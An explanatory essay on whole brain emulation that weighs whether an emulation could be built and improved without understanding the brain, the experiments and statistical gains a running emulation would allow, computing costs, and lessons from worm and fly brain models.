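# Could an emulated brain improve its own intelligence? Emulation as a research tool and the need to understand the brain

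## What a brain emulation is, and whether one could be built without understanding the brain

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. To make one, researchers would map the brain's cells and connections in fine detail, work out how each part responds to the others, and run the resulting model on a computer, with a virtual or robotic body attached. The idea appears in science fiction as uploading. No human emulation exists, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly in the field.

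Scientists could pause, alter and rerun an emulated brain, which raises the questions of whether having one would speed up neuroscience and whether the emulation, or people working on it, could raise its intelligence without understanding how a brain produces intelligence. On the first question, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, expected emulation to give neuroscientists an ideal test bed for experiments. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes emulation models as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions. On the second question, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* opposes the research but almost takes for granted that a true emulation of a person could increase its own intelligence by modifying itself.

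Both answers depend on how much the builders would have to understand before they had an emulation at all.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where a program emulates a machine by imitating its low-level operations. In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

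They state the distinction mathematically. A system has a state x, a rule that turns the present state and the input I into the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Outputs that match only because someone chose G cleverly do not count.

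No model of a brain could pass a strict version of this test for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error grows until the copy no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The emulation then does something the original might have done.

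Zanichelli and colleagues use the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none, because it would contain the structures that store memories, not just a sample of the text they led to.

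Emulating a brain "at some chosen level of detail" assumes that its large-scale behaviour does not depend on the details below that level. Sandberg and Bostrom call this property scale separation. Computers have it, since one can predict what a program will do from its bits without following the electric currents underneath. For brains, Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of emulation, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. An informal poll at their workshop centred on the middle of the list, between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. They accept that emulation is infeasible if brains lack scale separation at every workable level. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call it a central unresolved question which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

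### The case that detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that the builders of a brain emulation need a database and a set of update rules. The database holds the low-level facts about one brain: the shape and type of every neuron, and the position, size and type of every synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another. The map of which neurons connect, and through which synapses, is called the connectome. The update rules specify how each neuron and synapse changes from moment to moment. Using both, a computer can simulate the whole system step by step, and the simulation should reproduce whatever the original brain does, even if nobody can explain it.

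Knowing how a piece of brain is organised and how it responds to signals is different from knowing why it is organised that way. Sandberg and Bostrom call knowledge of the "why" functional understanding. They think it entirely possible to know all the parts and interactions of a brain without having any insight into how these produce intelligence. Suppose that neurons bind the features of an object into a single concept by firing in rhythm. A model with the correct neurons and connections would fall into that rhythm by itself, even if its builders had never heard of the theory.

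Sandberg and Bostrom think the builders would still need some theory to decide which data to collect, and some knowledge of how the whole brain behaves to test the result. They expect the first builders to understand a wide range of low-level processes but to remain far from fully understanding the mind.

The best-known comparison comes from *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), which likens emulating a mind to porting software, that is, moving it to a new kind of machine. Programmers can port software without knowing how it works by translating it instruction by instruction. Writing an artificial intelligence from scratch would be like rewriting the software. Hanson adds that the person porting a program must understand the programming language of the original. For the brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Builders would need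 a good enough, though not perfect, model of how each unit's state changes as it interacts with its neighbours.

In 1994, Hanson expected such a model to exist because physics and chemistry are local and finite, and because brain states are stable against small disturbances, but he added that it might be hard to find. His later book *The Age of Em* argues from the brain's function, in a passage that Byrnes (2023) reproduces in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Brains evolved to process signals robustly, so the physical quantities that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from everything else going on in a cell. Artificial ears and eyes already exploit this insulation. Hanson expects people to understand the signal processing of single brain cells within a millennium at the most, so his argument depends little on how soon this happens.

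Sandberg and Bostrom note that copying a brain at a lower level, closer to physics than to functional modules, requires less understanding but more computation. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* thinks the computation required rules the project out, arguing that even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it has to simulate a chip transistor by transistor. The strength of this argument depends on whether a neuron is more like a transistor or more like a chip. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, if fairly simple neuron models suffice, emulating a mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations a second and one or two terabytes of memory. A single current graphics processor is fast enough but does not have enough memory. The Pong comparison is a serious objection only if simple neuron models leave out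 something essential, which is a question about biology.

### Byrnes's case for reverse-engineering first

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who comes to neuroscience from AI safety, thinks they leave out a great deal. He distinguishes two kinds of emulation by what their source code would look like. In an emulation built without understanding, line after line would record that neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain type of synapse. A reverse-engineered emulation would resemble unusually complicated machine-learning software. People could read its learning algorithms, and its variables would have names like "value function". Only what those algorithms had learned, such as one person's memories, beliefs and desires, would be giant tables of illegible numbers taken from a scan.

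Both routes begin with a human connectome, which Byrnes is eager for someone to collect, but he disagrees with Hanson about the next step. Hanson would have researchers measure the input-output behaviour of neurons until the model runs. Byrnes would have them work out how the brain's algorithms operate, use that to find what the scan missed, and go back to measure it. He supports this with eight examples from neuroscience, three of which bear directly on Hanson's condition.

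While a mother nurses, certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a deep brain region that regulates the body, fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. No synapses or electrical junctions link these cells. In a 2008 computer model by the physiologist Gareth Leng, they synchronize by releasing oxytocin and a second kind of chemical from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as inputs, and these chemicals spread through the surrounding fluid. Byrnes points out that anyone could have described the function at once: during suckling, release a pulse every few minutes. By his account, Leng and others took decades to derive the pulse from the properties of the cells, even though these neurons are unusually easy to reach and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce.

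Hanson's side can reply that the derivation succeeded. Release from dendrites and diffusion through fluid are local processes, so a programmer can put them in the update rules without knowing what the circuit is for. Sandberg and Bostrom had already listed chemical signalling through the fluid between cells among the things an emulation might have to include. On this reading, the case shows that people did not yet know the brain's "language" well, which Hanson never denied. But Byrnes also believes that Leng's model was the first to reproduce the pulses and the first to explain them, which would mean that in this one well-studied circuit, the copy did not come before the understanding.

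Byrnes's next example is how animals learn to avoid food that makes them sick. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food, but no aversion forms if the sickness comes within minutes or only after several days. Byrnes cites work by Adaikkan and Rosenblum showing that a new taste sets off two molecular processes in neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and they fade after about three and eight hours respectively. Researchers who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would be unable to make sense of their data on these cells. Byrnes suspects that similar slow processes help people resume a train of thought from earlier in the day. An emulation would need this ability to do research. He could not find the paper he half remembered in support of this idea.

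The solution is to add slow variables to the model of the cell. In the notation above, x must include some molecular quantities that take hours to decay, and f stays a local rule. Finding those quantities is harder, because it takes experiments that follow cells for many hours, and researchers have to suspect that there is something slow to look for. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large-scale recordings of brain activity still last minutes to hours.

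The last of the three is the most general. Some receptors on a neuron, called ionotropic, open a channel and let charged atoms through, which is easy to model. Others, called metabotropic, set off a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. The chain can alter the production of signalling molecules, switch genes on or off, or change the rules by which the cell's synapses learn, over almost any length of time. Byrnes argues that builders who lack functional understanding would have to trace these chains experimentally in every type of neuron that has them. He says this seems very hard, though he is not an expert on it.

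Sandberg and Bostrom report that the list of receptors is finite. The human genome has about 800 of this family, roughly half of them sensory, and in 2008 researchers were identifying the chemicals that bind to seven or eight previously unmatched receptors a year. Measurement might supply much of the rest. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about one proposed crash programme, a participant says the main obstacle is barcoding the proteins that span cell membranes, which means labelling them so that a scan can tell them apart. Solving that technical problem would not require a theory of the mind. But a complete list of receptors would not show what each one does inside each type of cell. Sandberg and Bostrom think that all such modulating interactions are probably crucial, and they call modelling them a sizeable challenge.

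Byrnes suggests that people favour copying the brain over understanding it because they imagine a few kinds of component arranged into a vast variety of circuits. He thinks there may be about as many kinds of component as kinds of circuit. He estimates that the brain has at most hundreds or a few thousand functional components, since only about 20,000 protein-coding genes specify the brain and the rest of the body. But the low-level components also have to come from those genes, so the same limit applies to them and the argument does not obviously support his view. The limit is also loose, because Sandberg and Bostrom observe that proteins combine and vary in ways that multiply the types of ion channel at least tenfold.

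The brain uses more kinds of basic operations, including slower ones, than the phrase "small units with limited states" suggests, though this does not show that a port is impossible. Byrnes's most damaging point is that builders who don't know what a component is for cannot tell whether a mismatch between model and brain matters, or when they have finished.

### Testing without understanding

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, agreed in an interview that building an emulation does not require a total understanding of the brain (Muehlhauser 2014, *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation*). But he faulted the 2008 report for concentrating on scans of structure and passing over system identification. In this engineering method, researchers treat a piece of the brain as a black box, record the signals that go in and come out, and fit a mathematical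 function that turns one into the other. His evidence was Ted Berger's work on a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, which applied the method to a small piece of tissue. A piece is finished when its function predicts signals that were not used to fit it, even if nobody knows what the piece is for.

Koene also asked whether a good model of something might already be understanding. He thinks it increasingly counts as understanding in biology. This makes the two camps harder to separate, but the distinction between modelling and understanding is still useful for improving a brain. Someone could have a function that predicts a brain's output and still not know which change inside the brain would make a person cleverer.

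The method also needs recordings of neural activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a whole mammalian brain to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how function follows from structure in small animals, then using scans to infer function in larger brains. The builders of a human emulation would therefore check most of its parts by inference, and check the whole by seeing whether it behaved like the person who was scanned.

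Machine learning could fill some of the gaps, but *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* objects that training the missing parts until the whole performs well selects for any parts that work, most of which would not work the way the human ones do. The essay imagines a near-emulation that matches a person over thirty seconds, then slowly drifts as its inhuman learning rules take effect. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the emulation's dynamics, F, would no longer match the brain's dynamics, f.

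### What the builders would know afterwards

How an emulation is built determines what people could do with it. Hanson expects that people with a limited understanding of the brain would leave its internal structure mostly unchanged. His age of uploads ends when someone either achieves human-level artificial intelligence at a competitive cost or learns enough about the brain's high-level organisation to modify it substantially. Until then, he expects copies to run at different speeds but have broadly human minds.

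Byrnes describes the extreme case as a "binary blob", a file that perfectly imitates one intelligent and kind adult and can't be used for anything else. Changing random bits mostly just breaks it. He would welcome such a blob, because people could run many fast copies of a trustworthy person without giving anyone the means to build something stranger. A reverse-engineered emulation would be far easier to alter. Someone could train a new one with ten times as many neurons in its cortex, or replace its innate drives with a drive to maximise a company's share price. Byrnes doesn't think the blob is realistic even though he would like it to be, which is some reason to take his view seriously.

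Hanson's builders would know more than the blob suggests, though. Their emulation would consist of labelled parts. Each parameter, a number in the model that someone can change, would represent something physical, such as the strength of a synapse or the density of a receptor. The emulation's owners could turn all the receptors of one type up or down, much as a drug does, and rerun the same hour to see what happened. Hanson mentioned crude changes of this sort. But the builders would have no reason to expect any particular change to help. Byrnes's builders, by contrast, would know what the learning algorithm does but still couldn't decipher what it had learned.

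If Byrnes is right, people will understand the brain before they can emulate it, so the question of whether they could improve an emulation without understanding it hardly arises. But working emulations may exist for years before anyone can explain them if Hanson is right, and only in that period would anyone have to show that improvement without understanding is possible.

### Emulations that learn and emulations that do not

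The difference between brief and lasting changes in the brain matters if an emulation is to improve itself. Signals pass within milliseconds, and a busy synapse then responds more strongly or more weakly than usual for a short time, which modellers capture with one to three extra variables per synapse. Over minutes to hours, experience causes lasting changes in synapses and neurons. These lasting changes are called plasticity and are the basis of learning.

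An emulation could include the fast rules and leave out the slow ones, so its synapses would keep the strengths they had when the brain was scanned. It might recognise its family, speak, and reason for a while from what the original person knew. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* argues that such a copy, which it calls a "one-minute-human", might be accurate over one second or thirty, but not over ten minutes, let alone ten days. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar distinction in their ladder of success. An emulation that produces basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of sleep, reaches the third level, but the fourth requires the full human capacity to learn.

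An emulation could train itself only if it could learn, because training means changing lastingly through experience. It would also need to learn in order to study itself. A researcher who spends a month on a problem develops new concepts and habits, but a mind with fixed synapses would have to start again each time its short-term activity faded. The essay estimates that a one-minute-human would be about as useful as a modern language model, which also normally works with fixed parameters. Such a system can make some progress by keeping notes and rereading them. But it would have to record everything it found out in a form it could absorb within minutes, and practice would not make it better at using its notes. Other people could still experiment on it and change its parameters from outside.

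Byrnes's objections are also strongest for the slow rules. Taste traces that last for hours, receptors that change how synapses learn, and genes that switch on after an experience matter little if a copy only has to be accurate for thirty seconds. But a copy that has to learn for a year as the original would have needs all of these mechanisms that affect learning, and errors in them add up. Its builders would also take far longer to discover mistakes. The easiest emulation to build without understanding the brain is therefore one with fixed synapses, which cannot train itself.

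## What experiments a running emulation would allow

Even an emulation that cannot learn would let neuroscientists run experiments that nobody can run on a working human brain today. Its complete state would be stored as numbers in a computer's memory, so researchers could read, edit, save and copy it.

### What an experimenter could do

Recording is the plainest example, because an emulation has to compute all the values it models in order to run, and an experimenter can read them. By contrast, Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at once. The best attempts cover about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and about 80 percent of the brain of a larval zebrafish. They usually take 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to follow the neurons' firing. In people, implanted electrodes pick up a few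 thousand neurons at best, out of 86 billion. Chemical signals are even harder to record, because researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of substances that modulate brain activity.

Recordings of an emulated brain's activity would be hard to store. Asimov Press calculates that sampling 86 billion neurons 200 times a second gives 17.2 trillion values a second. At one byte each, an hour of recording would fill about 62 petabytes. But the experimenter wouldn't need to keep it all, because they could save the starting state, rerun the same hour, and look at the neurons they ignored the first time.

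An experimenter could also set the state of the brain, for example by making one chosen neuron fire or by flooding one synapse with transmitter. The closest technique in animals is optogenetics, in which researchers genetically alter neurons so that light switches them on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues don't consider it viable in living human brains, because of the ethical barriers and the difficulty of delivering the genes precisely and getting light deep into the tissue safely. Magnetic stimulation and implanted stimulators do work in people, but they affect large populations of neurons together. An emulation would allow finer control, but Sandberg and Bostrom point out that signals put straight into an emulated brain have to make sense as neural signals, and most arbitrary patterns would not.

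Silencing cells would be easy, because the program could simply skip them. Neurologists have learned a lot from strokes, but a stroke destroys whatever its blood vessel supplied, and the damage is often permanent. In an emulation, an experimenter could switch off one type of cell throughout the brain for ten minutes and then switch it back on. Adding cells would be harder, because a new neuron needs connections and the experimenter would have to invent them, since the scan contains none for it.

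The same person could change a parameter, such as how quickly one kind of synapse recovers after use, or rewire the emulated brain by deleting a connection or moving it to another cell. In a living person, drugs can shift some parameters, though usually in many places at once, and nobody can reroute chosen connections.

Copying and going back to a saved state have no counterpart in biology at all. Mapping synapses destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot map a whole brain, teach its owner something, and map it again. With an emulation that learns, they could compare the file from before the lesson with the file from after it. They could also restore the earlier file, and the subject would come to the next test without practice, boredom or any memory of the last one. (Whether a person would agree to this is a separate matter.)

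To repeat a run exactly, the program has to reuse the same random numbers and add up each neuron's inputs in the same order every time. Rounding errors depend on the order, and a chaotic system magnifies them.

Finally, an experimenter could change the emulation's speed, or pause it between two steps, inspect it, and resume. Slowing the emulation doesn't affect the result if its virtual world slows down by the same amount. It does matter if the emulation has a robot body or has to talk to people. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than biological brains if computing power is scarce.

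### Two copies that differ in one parameter

Several of these operations can be combined to run an experiment that is impossible with people. Sandberg and Bostrom note that recorded sensory input is repeatable, so different variants of one emulation can receive exactly the same sights and sounds. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether faster recovery of a certain type of synapse would improve reasoning. In a common model of short-term change, each synapse has a pool of resources that runs down with use and then refills. The experimenter saves the emulation's state, makes two copies, and shortens the refilling time of those synapses by a tenth in one copy. Both copies then take the same test, with the same input and the same random numbers wherever the model uses them.

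The gain from this can be estimated with invented but reasonable numbers. In this example, people's scores on the test have a standard deviation of 15 (a variance of 225), and one person's score varies between sittings with a standard deviation of 5 (a variance of 25). An 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of d points, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, requires about 7.84 × V / d² treated-minus-untreated differences, where V is the variance of a single difference.

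With two groups of people, each difference is between two different people, so V = 2 × (225 + 25) = 500. Detecting a one-point effect takes 3,920 differences, or 7,840 people.

Two copies begin as the same person, so the 225 drops out of V. If each copy has its own random noise, V = 2 × 25 = 50, and the experiment needs 392 pairs. If the copies share their noise, their scores will tend to rise and fall together, and V = 2 × 25 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the scores. At r = 0.9, V is 5 and about 40 pairs are enough, so the experiment needs 80 runs instead of 7,840 people. Statisticians already use this method, called common random numbers, in other simulations.

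Researchers can get part of this gain without an emulation by testing the same volunteers with and without a drug. This also removes the variance of 225 between people and reduces the number of volunteers needed to 392. But volunteers remember the first test, and the method fails for any change that doesn't wear off.

The rest of the gain depends on r, which could be much lower than 0.9. At first the two copies differ only at the altered synapses. Then a neuron fires in one copy and not in the other, and the difference spreads. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so a small disturbance can affect behaviour. After a while the copies may be thinking about different things. Their noise is then no longer shared, and the number of pairs needed rises back towards 392. This would affect short tests less than long ones. A third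 copy with a trivial change, such as one extra spike, would be a useful control because it would show how far two runs diverge through chaos alone.

The experimenter also needs 40 different starting states or 40 different sets of random numbers, because repeating one pair exactly gives the same answer 40 times.

All 40 pairs also use the same brain. If the true effect of the change varies between people with a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting an average effect of one point takes about 7.84 × 9, or 71, different brains, however many times each one is run. Asimov Press expects the first emulations to be generic, with data pooled from many individuals, in which case the result might not hold for any actual person. These limits are serious for general neuroscience, but they matter much less to someone who only wants to improve one particular emulation, because they only need to know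 the effect on that brain.

### The claim that emulations would be a test bed

Sandberg and Bostrom, who called emulation an ideal test bed, described a layer of software around the emulated brain that would make backups, collect diagnostic information and offer services to outside experimenters. They expected strong demand for virtual test animals, if these became realistic enough, as a faster and cheaper way to test biomedical hypotheses. They also thought early emulations could help settle which biological details matter. For example, researchers could run the emulated brain with and without the diffusion of some chemical between cells to see whether it affects thinking.

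Recent versions of the claim are more modest. Asimov Press argues that emulations would be as easy to manipulate as a computer model and as realistic as a real nervous system, and that researchers could run at least some experiments digitally before trying them in living subjects. It says this would save resources in mental health research, for example.

*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) criticises the usual method in neuroscience, which is to observe an effect, form a hypothesis and test it. The paper argues that nearly every hypothesis is wrong because the brain has hundreds of regions, thousands of cell types and perhaps millions of types of molecule. Chip designers do better because they know their components and can simulate a design before building it. Boyden and Körding want to reach the same position with *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers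 would stimulate the neurons singly and in groups, measure how the others respond, and build a model from the results. If the model's predictions kept succeeding, people could use it to screen drugs or to study internal states that have no obvious effect on behaviour.

They add that researchers would at first have to check the model against living worms, for example by removing the same ion channel or stimulating the same neuron in both and comparing the results. Even a model that still needs checking can save a lot of work. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 possible changes to a brain would really help, and a model correctly classifies 90 percent of both the useful and the useless changes. Researchers could use it to select 9 of the 10 useful changes and 99 of the 990 useless ones, which would leave them 108 candidates to check instead of 1,000. But only one in twelve of those candidates would really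 help, so researchers shouldn't believe a surprising result from the model alone.

### What a model leaves out, and where it goes wrong

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam asks whether a simulated brain could take an antidepressant, get drunk on virtual wine, or wake up with virtual caffeine. He was criticizing a large IBM simulation whose neurons added up their inputs and fired but had no receptors for a drug to act on. Naam writes science fiction about uploading and believes it is possible, so he isn't objecting to the idea in principle.

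Caffeine works mainly by blocking adenosine receptors, so a model without those receptors has nothing for it to block. The programmers could imitate caffeine by making the neurons more excitable, but they would be assuming the effect, and running the model would not test whether caffeine really has it. The largest simulation so far has as many neurons as a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it includes four types of receptor, two for the transmitter glutamate and two for GABA. Someone could use it to try a sedative that acts on one of those GABA receptors, but not caffeine or an antidepressant that works through serotonin.

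Naam adds that the simulations he looked at had no glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and no way for one neuron to affect another through its electric field. He concedes that these omissions may not matter, since engineers simulate bridges accurately without following every molecule. That argument is reasonable for a brain in its ordinary state but weaker for experiments, because an experimenter may well want to change something the builders left out as unimportant.

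The parameters that a model does include can also be wrong, even when its output matches the measurements. Suppose a neuron's output equals its excitation minus its inhibition, and researchers have measured an output of 6. One model has an excitation of 10 and an inhibition of 4, while another has 8 and 2. If the inhibition is removed, the first model predicts an output of 10 and the second predicts 8. Recording the normal brain for longer won't show which model is right, but blocking the inhibition in real tissue will. Zanichelli and colleagues write that different sets of parameters can produce similar outputs, and that recordings of undisturbed activity are often not enough to choose between them. They therefore want far more data from experiments that deliberately disturb neurons.

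Living circuits also counteract changes made to them. Boyden and Körding mention that work on a small cluster of crab neurons showed how circuits keep themselves in balance, and that the principle held in mammals. An emulation that lacks one of these balancing mechanisms may run well enough until someone alters it, because the mechanism has little to do in a normal brain. But a change that real neurons would cancel within days could then last indefinitely in the emulation.

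A change that made someone much more intelligent than any human would take the brain outside the range of brains that researchers had used to fit the model, where its predictions about biology are least trustworthy. A mismatch with biology would spoil a result about human brains, but it matters less for self-improvement, because someone improving an emulation only has to measure whether the emulation reasons better, not whether the same change would work in tissue.

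Researchers have few ways to check whether an emulation's results hold in biological human brains. Surgeons sometimes remove brain tissue during operations, and researchers can keep slices of it alive for a time, block particular channels with drugs, and record from single cells. These experiments would show whether a synapse responds to a change as the emulation predicted. They can't show whether the change helps a person think, so that evidence would have to come from animals or drug trials.

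### What a run would cost

The computing power needed to emulate a human brain is very uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the 2008 range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on the level of detail. Most current estimates assume fairly simple neurons and fall near the bottom of that range.

A 2026 analysis on an internet forum estimated that the emulation would need about 20,000 H100-class processors, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. At $2 per processor-hour, 20,000 processors would cost $40,000 an hour. The analysis put the emulation's speed at one to five times that of a human. These figures are rough, and the author worked out many of them with the help of an AI model.

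The processor count is roughly consistent with the memory an emulation would need. Asimov Press estimates that a human emulation would need one to three petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the brain's state alone would take 12,500 to 37,500 of them. Asimov Press also gives a total of 20,000 processors, but this is only weak confirmation, because its figure is for the simplest possible neurons, while the forum analysis assumes neurons with five compartments each and then subtracts large savings from better software. Both estimates also rely on work by Zanichelli and colleagues, so they are not independent.

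For the five-compartment model, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s at the time. Most of the gap comes from how often the program updates its synapses. The usual method updates all of them every tenth of a millisecond, while an event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that the event-driven method could cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude, but they add that most of the necessary software doesn't exist yet and that the savings may shrink in large, dense networks with a lot of activity. Their model also omits long-term plasticity, modulating chemicals and glia, so researchers couldn't use it to test an antidepressant or watch a memory form.

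The speed estimate, which comes from calculating the time available for each step, is less well supported. If the emulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond and runs at five times human speed, the processors have 20 microseconds to finish each step and exchange signals. With 20,000 processors, each has to update 4.3 million neurons, which the forum analysis estimates takes 11 microseconds. At ten times human speed, the whole step has to take no more than 10 microseconds, which is less than the update alone needs. Nobody has come close to these speeds. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes the human-sized simulation mentioned above, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 3,503 machines with four graphics processors each. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, even though it had simple neurons and far fewer synapses than a human brain. Asimov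 Press says that the processors spent much of their time waiting for signals from one another.

If running an emulation costs $40,000 an hour, a budget of $100 million a year pays for 2,500 hours. The number of experiments depends mostly on how long each copy has to run.

| Each copy runs for | Cost of one pair at human speed | Pairs a year at human speed | Pairs a year at five times human speed |
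|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1,333 | 75,000 | 375,000 |
| 1 hour | $80,000 | 1,250 | 6,250 |
| 30 days | $57.6 million | 1 | 8 |

If each question needs 40 pairs and each copy takes an hour-long test, the budget covers about 31 questions a year at human speed and 156 at five times that speed. If chaos removes the benefit of the shared noise and each question needs 392 pairs, it covers only 3 and 15. At the speeds that *Digital Twin Brain* reached, one emulated hour would cost roughly $1.8 to $3.3 million at the same $2 per processor-hour. The whole budget would then buy 30 to 55 hours, too few for even one such question.

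Needing fewer tests doesn't necessarily save money. At human speed, 40 pairs of hour-long runs cost $3.2 million. If it costs $200 to recruit and test a volunteer, the trial with 7,840 people costs about $1.6 million. The emulation becomes cheaper only if it runs at more than twice human speed or the price of computing falls. Until then, it would make sense to use it for experiments that researchers cannot do on volunteers, such as making one type of synapse recover faster throughout the brain.

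Brief experiments are the best value. A laboratory could afford tens of thousands of one-minute runs, each long enough to study how the brain recognises a face or holds a phone number in mind. Experiments on learning are more expensive. Comparing two copies that each study for a month uses more than half the annual budget at human speed, and 40 such pairs would cost $2.3 billion.

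## What models of worm, fly and mouse brains have taught so far

Nobody can yet do these experiments on an emulated human brain, but researchers have done small versions on models of worms and flies and checked some of the results in living animals. None of these models is a faithful emulation, and Schons wrote in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (October 2025) that no existing model was fully accurate. How much researchers can learn from each model depends on how much of it was measured and how much they had to tune.

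### Why the worm's wiring diagram was not enough

*C. elegans* was the first animal to have its whole nervous system mapped. John White and others published the map in 1986 after 15 years of work. It contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which join two cells electrically. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, about ten reconstructions of individual worms now exist. Yet four decades after the first map, nobody has emulated the worm faithfully. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on worm emulation, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain.

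The diagram shows where the synapses are, but not whether each one excites or inhibits, how strong it is, or how the receiving cell responds. Electrode recordings could supply some of this information, but they cover only a small share of the worm's ion channels, so modellers borrow values from other species. The 1986 map was also a composite of several animals. Up to 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same age and sex, and Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unclear how much this matters for a simulation.

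The largest known gap in worm simulations is that none includes neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on cells far from any synapse. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them, and biologists have matched 461 pairs of peptide and receptor. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated neurons one by one with light and recorded how the other neurons in the worm's head responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often failed to travel as the wiring predicted, because cells were also communicating outside their synapses. Some of these effects were fast, so modellers can't leave neuropeptides out of short simulations on the assumption that they act slowly.

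OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combined the worm's wiring diagram with models of its ion channels, muscles and body. Its simulated worm can crawl, but signals pass only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, also sends signals from the body back to the neurons. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in great detail, with 14 types of ion channel and compartments less than two micrometres long, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid. The simulated worm senses an attractive chemical and zigzags towards it.

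The BAAIWorm team fitted much of its model to data. It checked five representative neurons against electrode recordings and gave the rest parameters according to their functional group. A program then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the simulated neurons' activity resembled those in recordings of real worms. The mean squared error between the simulated and recorded correlations was 0.076, a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the team had used such recordings to set the synapses, this agreement shows that the fit worked but isn't a successful prediction.

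When the researchers removed the model neurons' branches, or the synapses and gap junctions, activity across the network broke down and the simulated worm moved forward less well. Almost any nervous system would fail without its connections, so this is a poor test of whether BAAIWorm resembles a real worm. A better test would remove a single type of cell from both and compare the changes in movement.

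Another approach predicts neural activity without using the wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and their predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. Doubling the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. These networks don't reproduce a worm's synapses, so an experimenter can't use them to test the effect of deleting one.

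### A whole fly brain with one tuned number

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but it has given clearer results. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain, using a connectome with more than 50 million synapses and predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases. They treated every neuron as the same simple unit, with a voltage v and an input g that follow two equations:

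dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. A neuron fires and resets when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. When it fires, each synapse it makes onto another neuron raises that neuron's input g by 0.275 millivolts if the synapse is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if inhibitory. These equations imply that about 160 excitatory synapses must signal at once to make a resting neuron fire, or fewer if they signal repeatedly in quick succession.

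The team tuned only the 0.275 value and took the other numbers from earlier work. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, they drove a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the mouthpart the fly feeds with. The model's synapses don't change with experience, so it can't learn.

Shiu and colleagues then switched on the sugar-sensing neurons and listed the 200 other neurons that responded most. They activated each of these alone to see whether it could drive MN9, and silenced each one in turn while the sugar neurons fired. In the model, 47 neurons could drive MN9, and 14 of these were also necessary at some level of sugar. Earlier laboratory work had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten types also responded to sugar, and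 eight of them drove MN9. The model was less accurate about which types are necessary. Flies are known to need five of the types, but only three of these reduced MN9's firing by more than 20 percent when silenced in the model.

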